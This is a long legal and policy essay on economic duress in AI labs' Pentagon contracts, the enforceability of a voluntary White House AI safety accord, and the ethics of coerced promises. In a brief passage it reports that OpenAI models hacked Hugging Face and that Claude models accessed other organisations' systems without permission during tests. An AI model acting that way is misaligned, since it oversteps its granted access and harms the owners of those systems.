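It won at trial, but lost in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but identified only two situations in which English courts had found such duress. In one, someone exploits his knowledge of a crime by threatening to report it. In the other, someone who faces a legal claim uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into giving it up.

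In one example of such manoeuvring, shipowners hired a ship to one customer and then, in breach of contract, let it to another. They assured the first customer that they would find a substitute and pay for any losses. Once it was too late for him to look elsewhere, they offered the substitute only if he dropped his claims. The Pakistani airline had done nothing like that. It had used its monopoly, and English law leaves the regulation of monopolies to Parliament.

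Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a wider test. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, he would have found duress if the airline had deliberately made the agent more vulnerable and had not genuinely believed that it had a defence to the claims. His test would give little help to a lab negotiating a new term, because he accepted that a company may use its bargaining power to demand something as a condition of a new contract, even if it knows it has no existing right to what it demands.

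If the Pentagon threatened only lawful actions, the lab would probably lose in England on either approach. Its chances are slightly better in the United States, where contracts carry a general duty of good faith. Lord Hodge expected courts to accept duress claims more readily in countries with such a duty.

### What contractors have had to prove

Contractors have pleaded duress against the US government for a century, and their most common obstacle has been showing that officials caused their difficulty. In *Fruhauf Southwest Garment Co. v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1953), Fruhauf, a Kansas company, had agreed to make 30,000 Army overcoats. An early revision set the price at $18.50 each, and the contract allowed further changes. In October 1947, the official in charge of the contract cut the price to $14, based on the costs of a manufacturer whose operations were not comparable, and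 stopped payments. He later raised the price to $15, but Fruhauf's bank wanted its loans repaid. The company appealed to the Secretary of War, then withdrew the appeal on 31 December and accepted $16.67. It later sued for $48,560.

Under the court's test, which courts still use, a contractor had to show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that circumstances permitted no alternative, and that the other side's coercive acts had caused those circumstances. Fruhauf did not meet this test. The price cuts may have been arbitrary, but officials had agreed to reconsider each one. The company could not wait for its appeal because of loans it had arranged itself, knowing that the price might change. The court added that even a contractor acting under duress had to use the appeal procedure in its contract before suing.

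Thirty years later, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles most government contract disputes, made the test more generous in principle in *Systems Technology Associates v. United States* (1983). The company had supplied computer equipment to the Environmental Protection Agency and was negotiating its final payment after the agency ended the contract. Officials knew it was short of money. Xerox, a creditor, had offered to waive interest if paid by 16 March 1979, and on that day the company accepted $1,200,639, less than half of what it had claimed.

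An administrative board had rejected the duress claim largely because the officials had acted within their legal rights. The Federal Circuit disagreed with that reasoning, holding that a lawful act can support a duress claim if it "violates notions of fair dealing by virtue of its coercive effect". The company still lost. Officials were responsible for only five or six weeks of the delay in negotiations that lasted about 14 months, and there was no evidence that they had caused the company's financial problems. The company had also received $145,571 more than its verified costs.

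A contractor won on appeal in the Federal Circuit's *Rumsfeld v. Freedom NY* (2003). Freedom made combat rations under a $17.2 million contract, and the government knew that Freedom had no other business. On 3 October 1986 an official approved a $700,000 progress payment, but the government then refused to release the money until Freedom signed a contract modification giving up almost all its claims. Freedom signed on 7 October.

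The Federal Circuit held that government pressure is wrongful in three situations: when the act is illegal, when it breaks an express term of the contract and officials have no good-faith belief that the contract allows it, and when it breaches the implied duty of good faith. Officials could have withheld the payment if they had honestly believed that Freedom was failing to perform, but they withheld it purely to get a signature. The court judged their conduct by their reason at the time and did not let the government substitute a better one later.

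Freedom also argued that an earlier modification came with a side agreement about future contracts. The court refused to recognise the side agreement because the signed document was, by its own terms, complete. A lab would face the same difficulty if it signed an all-lawful-uses term after an official privately assured it that the Pentagon had no plans for mass surveillance.

Two administrative cases show how narrow Freedom's route to cancellation is. In one, an Army Corps of Engineers contracting officer knew that the owner of NALCO, a contractor, faced financial ruin. The officer threatened to terminate the contract for default unless the owner accepted a low offer and signed away his claims. The board cancelled the settlement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Threats, Coercion, and Duress* (2018). SmallGovCon, a blog on government contracting, cautions that the decision depended heavily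 on its facts, including a cash crisis that the Corps had created, and that most settlements survive.

The other contractor, Sand Point, made an argument much closer to the lab's. It said that refusing to sign a modification would have ruined it economically, because NASA would have terminated its contract and it would have been disqualified from future federal contracts. The Public Contracting Institute's *Asserting Duress in Signing a Modification* reports that the board rejected this argument because NASA had a contractual right to terminate for late performance and Sand Point had negotiated the modification's terms.

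Even an official's threat to break a contract may not by itself amount to duress, as the U.S. Supreme Court established in *Hartsville Oil Mill v. United States* (1926). A win at trial can also be overturned on appeal, as when the Federal Circuit reversed a finding that North Star Steel had agreed under duress to amend a contract involving a federal power agency.

### When the government claimed to be the victim

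In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942), the government tried to use the same doctrine against a supplier. During the First World War it had needed ships urgently, and Bethlehem was the largest shipbuilder in the world. The two sides signed thirteen contracts, which cost about $109 million to perform and earned Bethlehem about $24 million in profit, or 22 percent of that cost. The government later argued that it had been forced to accept the company's terms or risk losing the war.

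The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's claim of duress. The government's negotiators had not felt compelled, and Bethlehem had at one point offered to accept terms set by the government. More importantly, Congress had authorised the president to take over Bethlehem's shipyards or to order ships at a price he set himself, leaving the company to sue if it thought the price too low. With those powers, the government could hardly claim that it had no choice but to accept Bethlehem's terms. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he did not want federal courts to enforce what he considered an unjust bargain.

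If the Pentagon had accepted a lab's limits because it urgently needed the model, it would therefore struggle to cancel them for duress, because it has other suppliers and can invoke the Defense Production Act. *Bethlehem* is less helpful to a lab that gave way to the government. The Court wrote that Congress may draft businesses as well as soldiers in wartime, so a lawful threat to use such a power is part of any defence supplier's bargaining with the government.

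### Was the Pentagon's threat improper?

The lab's lawyers would have to separate the ultimatum into parts, because the Pentagon had a right to do some of what it threatened.

| Threatened measure | Would a court call the threat improper? | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying the model | No. The lab had no right to a new contract | Ending an existing contract early, solely to force a change to it, might breach the duty of good faith |
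| Designation under Section 3252 | Probably. Lin held that the statute does not cover an open dispute over terms | An appeal court may reverse her, and some faults in the actual designation were procedural |
| Exclusion under Section 4713 | Probably not, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands | Even a lawful power can be coercive if officials use it to win a contract term |
| Ban on defence companies' private dealings with the lab | Yes. The government conceded that no statute allowed it | On 24 February, Hegseth may have meant only defence work |
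| Order under the Defense Production Act | Unclear. No court has decided whether the Act could remove the lab's limits | Officials may say in good faith that they will use a power whose scope is disputed |

The lab's duress claim depends mostly on whether the two designations were lawful. If both were, the lab can point only to the contractor ban and a general complaint of unfair dealing. If using either power in a contract dispute was unlawful, the Pentagon got the lab's signature by threatening an illegal act, which is the clearest kind of wrongful pressure under *Freedom NY*.

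Because the courts are currently split, it is unclear whether the lab's duress claim would succeed. The lab could argue that Hegseth threatened a designation that Lin later found illegal. The Pentagon could answer that he had another power available, which the D.C. Circuit has approved for this dispute. If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Judge Henderson's reading of that power, the lab's position would be much stronger.

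In the meantime, the lab has a good response under *Freedom NY*, which requires officials to rely on the reason they had when they applied the pressure. On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude and did not suggest that it was insecure. Michael's risk memo was dated 2 March, three days after the hypothetical signature. If the government's only purpose on 27 February was to obtain a contract term, it should not be able to justify the pressure later by citing a fear of sabotage.

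One weakness in that argument is that Freedom already had a contract limiting when the government could withhold payment, whereas the lab may have been negotiating a new one. The duty of good faith applies to existing contracts, so it gives a lab much less protection in bargaining for the next one. If the lab had an existing agreement, its best argument would be that the new term was a forced change to that agreement. The Pentagon could also argue that the lab's insistence on its limits was itself the risk, because the D.C. Circuit majority read Section 4713 to cover a supplier's conduct regardless of motive.

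Elhauge, a legal scholar, has proposed that courts deciding whether to uphold a contract modification should look for a "contrived threat", roughly one that the party would have had no reason to carry out except to gain a bargaining advantage. Under this test, the Pentagon's threat to interfere with defence companies' private use of a restricted model would probably be contrived, since it had little other reason to do so, but it had its own reasons to stop buying the model. The exclusion from defence subcontracts is harder to classify, because officials might have wanted it for security even if they had never hoped to get the lab to sign.

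### Did the threat make the lab sign?

A lab that resisted the term for months and then signed at the deadline has good evidence that the threat changed its mind. Under the Restatement's commentary, it is enough that the improper part of the ultimatum contributed substantially to the decision, even if the lab had other reasons to sign.

The Pentagon would argue that the lab agreed because of the deal's commercial value. Rivals were ready to sign, and a board might decide on ordinary business grounds that keeping two restrictions was not worth losing a large customer. The lab's best evidence against this would be board papers from that week. They would support the duress claim if they showed the directors weighing the contract's value against the billions of dollars that a blacklist could cost, but would weaken it if they showed the directors mostly discussing the risk of losing ground to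 OpenAI.

A lab would also weaken its duress claim by winning last-minute concessions, such as persuading the Pentagon to add a sentence on surveillance at 4:30 p.m., even if they improved the contract only slightly. In both *Bethlehem* and Sand Point's case, real negotiation counted as evidence that the complaining side had agreed voluntarily. The lab could reply that people bargain with kidnappers too, and that winning a small concession does not make the remaining terms voluntary. This is reasonable, but judges have not been very receptive to it from companies with lawyers.

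Signing under protest would help to prove reluctance. It would not prove duress, since Systems Technology Associates protested repeatedly and still lost.

The companies that accepted all-lawful-uses terms in 2026 would find duress harder to prove than the imagined lab would. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, Google or the others with a designation. A threat can be implied, and the companies may have concluded from what happened to Anthropic that they risked the same treatment. But a company that signed for that reason would have to show that officials meant the warning for it too. OpenAI's public defence of its agreement as better than Anthropic's would also make a later claim of duress awkward.

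### Did the lab have a reasonable alternative?

The lab's most serious problem is that Anthropic refused to sign and won an injunction 27 days after the deadline, only 17 days after it sued. The Pentagon would argue that the lab had a reasonable alternative to signing, because a company in the same position took it.

The lab would reply that a court must judge its choice by what it knew at 5 p.m. on 27 February, when nobody had tested these powers in a dispute like this. The lab could also suffer lasting damage within a month, because a customer that has moved to another model may not return. Loral's lawsuit was likewise inadequate because the harm would have arrived before the remedy. The lab could not count on compensation afterwards, because the Administrative Procedure Act, on which much of Anthropic's case relied, does not provide for money damages.

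Going to court can be a reasonable alternative to signing, even if it is painful and might fail. A lab's lawyers could ask for an emergency order within days. The judges in *Fruhauf* expected a company whose bank was impatient to pursue its appeal, and a lab with billions of dollars and many other customers is in far less danger. Under the government contract cases, even "the threat of considerable financial loss" does not amount to duress.

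Whether the designation was lawful affects both parts of the claim, in opposite directions. If it was clearly illegal, the threat was improper, but a court would probably have stopped the Pentagon from carrying it out, so the lab could have refused. If it was lawful, no court would have stopped it and the lab had much less choice, but the Pentagon was threatening something it was entitled to do.

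To win, the lab would have to show that it was threatened with unlawful harm that a court could not have prevented in time. The strongest example is the threat to its business with defence companies. Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott, but a judge cannot easily protect a lab from contractors that quietly stop renewing subscriptions to please the Pentagon. The lab would still need evidence that its customers were likely to leave within weeks, and that losing them would have threatened the company's survival as well as its profits.

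A start-up with one defence contract and two months' cash would have a stronger claim than Anthropic, because it could not afford two lawsuits and might fail before the first hearing. Its position would resemble Freedom's or NALCO's if the government had helped cause its financial weakness, for instance by withholding money owed to it. The doctrine is therefore least useful to the largest labs, whose models the Pentagon has the most reason to want.

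### Cancelling in time, and what follows

A threatened party must act fairly soon after the pressure ends. If the lab delivers its model, takes the Pentagon's money for a year and complains only when a new administration arrives, a judge will probably find that it accepted the deal. The UK Supreme Court describes a Canadian case in which a manager at an investment firm made an employee sign for a client's debt on the spot, while the employee feared for his job. The Ontario court would have cancelled the agreement if the employee's later conduct had not affirmed it. The board in Sand Point's case also said that a contractor relying on duress must repudiate the contract.

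Like Loral, the lab could argue that it delayed its complaint for fear of retaliation. While the Pentagon could still designate it, complaining early might bring on the punishment it had signed to avoid. But Loral needed protection only until the last gears arrived, whereas the power to designate suppliers lasts as long as the statute does. A court would be reluctant to keep the right to cancel open for that long.

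A lab that repudiates quickly, say on 2 March, is back where it was on 27 February, without a deal and facing the same threat. It would then need an injunction against the designation, as Anthropic did, so signing would only have delayed the problem by a few days and added a lawsuit.

If a lab wins, the remedy depends on the kind of agreement it signed. If it agreed to change an existing contract, cancelling the change should restore the old limits for the remaining term, though government contracts usually let officials terminate for convenience. If it signed a new contract, it would probably have to give up the whole deal, not just the all-lawful-uses term. In *Bethlehem*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated promises as a single contract if there would have been no bargain without one of them, and the Pentagon regarded this term as essential.

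A duress claim can also take years to resolve. Freedom signed in October 1986, and the appeal court confirmed the duress finding in 2003. The ruling was still useful to Freedom because it was seeking money. A lab that wants to stop a use of its model gets little from a judgment that arrives after the model is obsolete, and cancelling a contract does not undo surveillance that has already taken place.

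A lab that signed a contract for outside audits under an illegal threat could make the same claim. A judge might consider audits a fairer bargain than an unlimited licence, but the deal's fairness would matter only for the kinds of threat that are improper when the deal is unfair.

### Policies that a lab changed by itself

Duress is a reason to cancel an agreement, so it doesn't apply to a policy that a lab rewrote alone. When Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in 2025, it made no promise to the government that a court could set aside. Neither did Anthropic when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a judge would have no contract to cancel even if someone proved that the Pentagon had frightened Anthropic into the change. Anthropic could restore the old wording through its own board.

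Outsiders cannot plead economic duress on a lab's behalf, because the right to cancel belongs to the threatened party, which may prefer to keep the deal. An employee or a member of the public who relied on the original policy would need a different legal claim.

A company that says it signed the Accord only because of White House pressure doesn't need a duress claim to leave, because the Accord created no legal obligation. It would need one if it had made the same promises in a binding contract. Whether the pressure also excuses the company morally is a separate question.

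The line is less clear where a lab changes a policy that forms part of its contracts. Anthropic's military limits were in a usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted. If a lab loosened such a policy under threat, it could tighten it again for future customers, but existing partners might insist on keeping the looser terms. The lab would then have to try to cancel its agreement with a partner that had made no threat. The Restatement allows this in principle when the threat came from someone outside the contract, unless the partner acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the threat, and had paid for or materially relied on the deal. The February dispute was so public that few defence companies could say they had no reason to know.

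## Who can enforce a voluntary safety pledge

A company that regrets signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence can stop complying, because the document contains no penalty. For example, one of the six signatories could hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, as promised, and then never let the auditor examine its models. Nobody could take the company to court for breaking the Accord itself; they would have to show that it had also broken a contract or a law.

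### What the six companies signed

The Accord is one page long, plus signatures. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. The monitoring must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. An independent board committee must oversee all this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

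These clauses do not define "independent", specify a standard for the auditor to apply, or require anyone to publish the results. The company that shut its auditor out could argue that it had "partnered" with one.

Two months later, on 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, since each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's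 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates make some failures easy to see, such as a company having no auditor on 1 January. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date without completing an audit.

Anthropic is reporting progress on a voluntary pledge to the task force, whose vice chairs include Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's memo against the company.

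The pressure on the labs at the September meeting came mostly from events, and news accounts describe no ultimatum like Hegseth's. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey, published a week before the signing, in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious damage. Congressional elections were five weeks away.

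Signing also helped the companies avoid a stricter law. President Trump opposed new federal safety legislation and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and a visible pledge helped him hold that position. Anthropic had another reason to seek goodwill because it had lost in the D.C. Circuit four days earlier. But its chief executive had been arguing publicly for slower development and told reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to Basu, so he probably did not sign reluctantly.

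### How companies kept the 2023 pledges

The Biden White House had obtained similar promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Of the Accord's six signatories, only xAI had not made the earlier promises.

The 2023 companies made eight commitments:

- test models for dangerous behaviour, using outside experts as well as staff
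- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to tell users that audio or images are AI-generated
- publish each model's abilities and limits
- study AI's risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They set no deadlines and accepted no penalties.

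*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

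A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Firms have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and the rubric gives points only for what they disclose. A company may also score points for a well-written account of a weak practice. The study therefore measures how far the public could check the promises, not how far the companies kept them. It also cannot show what the pledge caused, because a company that tests its models might have done so anyway.

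Even so, an average of 52 percent is poor for promises that companies made at the White House and could have partly kept by publishing a few pages. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies proactively disclose how they meet such commitments, in a form that others can verify. The Accord's auditors could verify these disclosures, but the companies have not promised to make the auditors' findings public.

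### Testing before release

President Trump had already set up one voluntary arrangement before the Accord, through his executive order of 1 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Under the order, developers can choose to submit models for government testing before release. A developer breaks no rule by declining, or by releasing a model after a poor result.

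In August 2024, before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before release. The institute continued this work under a new name after the change of president. The tests give companies free expertise, especially on subjects such as nuclear weapons where the government holds secret information, so companies may keep taking part without an enforcer for as long as they find the tests useful. A company is most likely to opt out when it expects the tests to delay a valuable product, which is also when the public has most reason to want them.

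An executive order gives instructions to officials, but the president would need authority from a statute to impose a general testing duty on private companies. Such orders also usually state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider could not sue to make the government run a test.

### Is the Accord a contract?

American courts enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives or promises something in exchange. President Trump signed the Accord, but it contains promises only from the companies. The government did not agree to buy anything, pay anything or refrain from acting against any company.

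A lawyer trying to enforce the pledge would do better to argue that the six companies made promises to one another. Mutual promises can form a contract, and each company had an interest in its rivals accepting the same burdens. The argument would still probably fail, because courts do not enforce an agreement whose parties never meant it to have legal effect, and everyone involved presented this one as voluntary. A judge would also struggle to decide what counts as a "robust" control. Even without those problems, the company suing would have to prove that a rival's missing audit had cost it money.

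Someone who relied on a promise can sometimes enforce it without a contract, if enforcement is the only way to prevent an injustice. A hospital that chose a model because its maker had promised an independent audit might try this. The hospital would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a pledge that the maker was free to abandon.

Officials may have given the companies private assurances about future regulation, but these would bind the government only if the officials had actual authority to give them. Anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that they did not. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee acting for a federal insurer told Idaho farmers that their whole wheat crop qualified for insurance. A regulation that the farmers had never seen excluded most of it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the government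 did not have to pay. A president has far more authority than a local committee, but he cannot make promises on behalf of Congress.

### Suing over a false statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no law required them to make those particular promises.

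The FTC would have a good case if the company with the idle auditor told customers that an independent firm had audited its models, but almost no case if the company announced that it was leaving the Accord, because honestly announcing a change of mind would not deceive anyone. The strength of the case would be somewhere in between if the company stayed silent while its name remained on the White House document. The FTC could then argue that customers would take the silence to mean that the audits were going ahead.

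The FTC can punish a company for breaking a pledge it still claims to keep, but not for withdrawing the pledge, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who worries about the FTC will advise a lab to write "we aim to" instead of "we will", as the companies did in December about their board meetings.

Penalties can also be slow. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and the company can be fined if it violates that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Only the FTC can enforce this statute, but many states have similar laws, some of which let customers sue.

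The FTC is already investigating two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The inquiry predates the Accord and has produced no public finding. Safety advocates may welcome it, but an administration could use the same power to punish a critic. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

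Investors have a separate claim if a company misled them about something important. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company did so knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The rule covers private as well as public share sales, so it applies to OpenAI's fundraising. A stricter law applies when a company first sells shares to the public, and buyers then don't have to prove that a false statement in the offering documents was deliberate. Basu reports that Anthropic had prepared such documents by late September and warned investors in them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings protect a company against later claims that it failed to disclose the risk.

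Courts often dismiss lawsuits based on general statements of good intentions. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code. The judges considered such a code aspirational, not a statement that everyone was obeying it. Specific statements are legally riskier for companies. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, shareholders sued Massey Energy over what it had told them about safety, and the case settled for $265 million.

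A lab's statement that "we take safety seriously" is therefore unlikely to cost it money, but a statement that its auditor has approved its controls might. Investors who win damages recover their own losses on the shares, so a member of the public harmed by an unaudited model would get nothing from the investors' lawsuit.

### State laws

California's SB 53 offers the most direct way to make part of the Accord enforceable. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. Once a lab writes its external audit into that framework, the state can sue if the audit does not happen.

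The law's ban on false statements also covers statements about catastrophic risk that a developer makes outside its framework, so a false claim about an audit could be illegal even if the framework never mentioned the Accord.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but the Accord also covers models that hack into other companies' systems on a much smaller scale. A lab could keep its promises about biological weapons, neglect the ones about smaller-scale hacking, and give California little to sue over. The lab can also describe its audits vaguely.

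New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The lawsuit and the publicity would matter more than the fine to a company with annual revenue in the billions.

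California also passed the country's first law on AI audit standards in September, according to The News International. Such a standard could fill one of the largest gaps in the Accord by giving a judge something to measure an audit against.

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on an elected attorney general choosing to bring a case. Private citizens who have been harmed usually have to sue under older laws. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and Duball reports that they base it on California's law against unauthorised computer access. They therefore do not have to show that OpenAI broke a safety pledge.

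### Government contracts and prosecutors

An agency could turn the Accord into a legal duty by requiring its AI suppliers to comply with it. The General Services Administration's civilian clause already requires contractors to report when they weaken a model's guardrails, and the agency could add a requirement for annual audits. A supplier that skipped its audit would then breach its contract.

The company might also owe much more than the contract price. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. This would give employees at each company a strong financial reason to enforce the Accord.

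The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the false statement must have mattered to the decision to pay. If officials knew that a lab had no working auditor and kept paying, the lab would have a good defence. The government can also have an employee's case dismissed. Enforcement through contracts therefore depends largely on whether agencies care about the audits.

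On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) gave prosecutors a weaker tool, guidance on how to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors already consider such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo cites the Accord in explaining that companies should have rigorous controls and fix problems quickly.

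Ignoring the Accord is not a crime, and the Justice Department says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. But if a model contributes to a crime and prosecutors investigate the lab, the absence of the controls it had promised could count against it. A company's lawyers will probably take the department's guidance more seriously than a president's appeal to conscience. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that one of the officials responsible for the guidance recommended "accounting for its risks" by limiting what AI agents may do, monitoring them in real time and welcoming independent tests.

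All of this enforcement happens after something has gone wrong. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues that existing laws will punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only once the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders. That change would matter more than a larger fine, because a lab's managers and directors may now be the only people who learn that an audit went badly.

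### Can a lab hold the government to its side?

The government promised nothing in the Accord, so the signatories have nothing to enforce against it. A lab that wants officials to promise, for example, not to use its model to track Americans needs a contract, and even a valid contract gives it limited protection.

Most federal procurement contracts let the government terminate for convenience, which means it can end the contract without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. The supplier recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The government may have this right even if the contract omits the clause. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a housing project under a contract with no such clause. The Court of Claims treated the clause as part of the contract anyway, because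 regulations required it.

If the Pentagon terminates a contract, it ordinarily loses the right to use the model, so it cannot keep using the model without the agreed limits. But the threat of termination can discourage a lab from objecting to a suspected breach, because officials can end the contract and buy from a less demanding rival. To win damages for a termination, the lab would generally have to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, which courts seldom find.

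The government can also change the laws that affect a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the plaintiff had bought surplus silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which agreed to ship it promptly. The federal body then running the railways stopped carrying silk as freight, so the shipment was late, and the price of silk fell in the meantime. The Supreme Court denied him compensation, holding that the United States as a contracting party was not liable for obstacles created by its "public and general acts as a sovereign". Lawyers call this the sovereign acts doctrine. Without it, anyone with a government contract could claim compensation whenever a general law made the contract less valuable.

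The Court explored the doctrine's limits in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting item called "supervisory goodwill" towards their legally required capital. Congress abolished this treatment in 1989. As a result, three banks fell short of the requirements. Regulators seized two of them, and all three sued.

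The banks won seven to two, though the majority did not agree on the reasons. Justice Souter's lead opinion distinguished a promise not to change the law from a promise to pay if the law changes. Courts will not find that the government made the first kind of promise unless it did so in unmistakable terms. Souter read these contracts as the second kind, in which the government accepts the cost of a change in the law, as an insurer accepts the cost of a fire without promising to prevent it. He also refused to treat the 1989 law as the kind of general act that had excused the government in *Horowitz*, because a substantial part of its effect was to free the government from its own contracts.

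A lab could use *Winstar* if its contract made clear that the government would pay when a change in law or policy removed an agreed limit. The lab would usually receive only money, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States, can rarely order an agency to stop doing something. That remedy suits a savings bank seeking compensation better than a lab trying to prevent surveillance, and the people under surveillance would receive nothing.

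A new president inherits the government's contracts, because the United States signed them, but can drop its policies. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his successor can revoke the June 2026 order just as quickly. Trump signed the Accord personally, but the next president will have made no such promise.

### Does a pledge made from fear bind morally?

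Trump's phrase "morally binding" is odd for a pledge that the companies made under political pressure, because many people think pressure releases a person from a promise. Thomas Hobbes disagreed, writing in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants entered into by fear, in the condition of mere nature, are obligatory". By "mere nature" he meant life without a government. In his view, a captive who promises his enemy a ransom has to pay it, because he received his life in exchange, and a weak ruler who accepts a bad peace out of fear has to keep it.

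Hobbes argued that fear does not cancel an agreement, because everyone acts from fear of something worse. People set up governments because they fear one another, so if fear cancelled agreements, it would also cancel the agreement on which government rests. He allowed an exception where the law releases the promiser. A man who promises money to a thief must pay "till the civil law discharge" him, which modern law does through the doctrine of duress.

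In Hobbes's view, a lab that signed out of fear must keep its promise unless a law releases it. He also thought that subjects make their agreement with one another, and that the sovereign cannot break it because he is not a party to it. A pledge would therefore bind the lab but not the government, which is close to the legal position under the Accord.

John Locke gave the standard reply to Hobbes in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A robber who forces someone at dagger point to sign away his estate gains no right to it, and neither does a conqueror who does the same to a nation. For a promise made to the person who issued the threat, Locke's question of whether someone can acquire a right by doing wrong is better than Hobbes's question of whether the victim chose. If the Pentagon had obtained an all-lawful-uses term by threatening an illegal blacklist, it would be strange for the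 Pentagon to complain that the lab wronged it by trying to escape the term.

Adam Smith took a position between them. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he considered a traveller who promises a highwayman money to save his life. Smith did not think the traveller had to ruin himself to keep his word, but he thought breaking it always carried some dishonour.

"Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation" (1993), by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, argues that coerced agreements are real agreements and create real obligations. In her view, people who make an agreement commit themselves jointly, as if they were making a decision together. Each then owes it to the others to conform, and no one can cancel the agreement alone. A coerced person can enter such a commitment. But Gilbert treats these obligations as different in kind from moral requirements, and morality may permit or even require the victim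 to break the agreement.

One objection to Gilbert's theory is that an obligation with no moral weight of its own is hardly an obligation. On T. M. Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), there is no obligation here, because a promise creates a duty only if the promiser was adequately free. Gilbert can reply that her theory explains who may complain. If Meta drops its audits, a stranger can criticise it for being careless, but Google can also complain that Meta broke an agreement with it. This is a fair description of how groups behave, and it gives "morally binding" some practical meaning in an agreement that no court will enforce, though it gives less guidance on what Meta ought to do.

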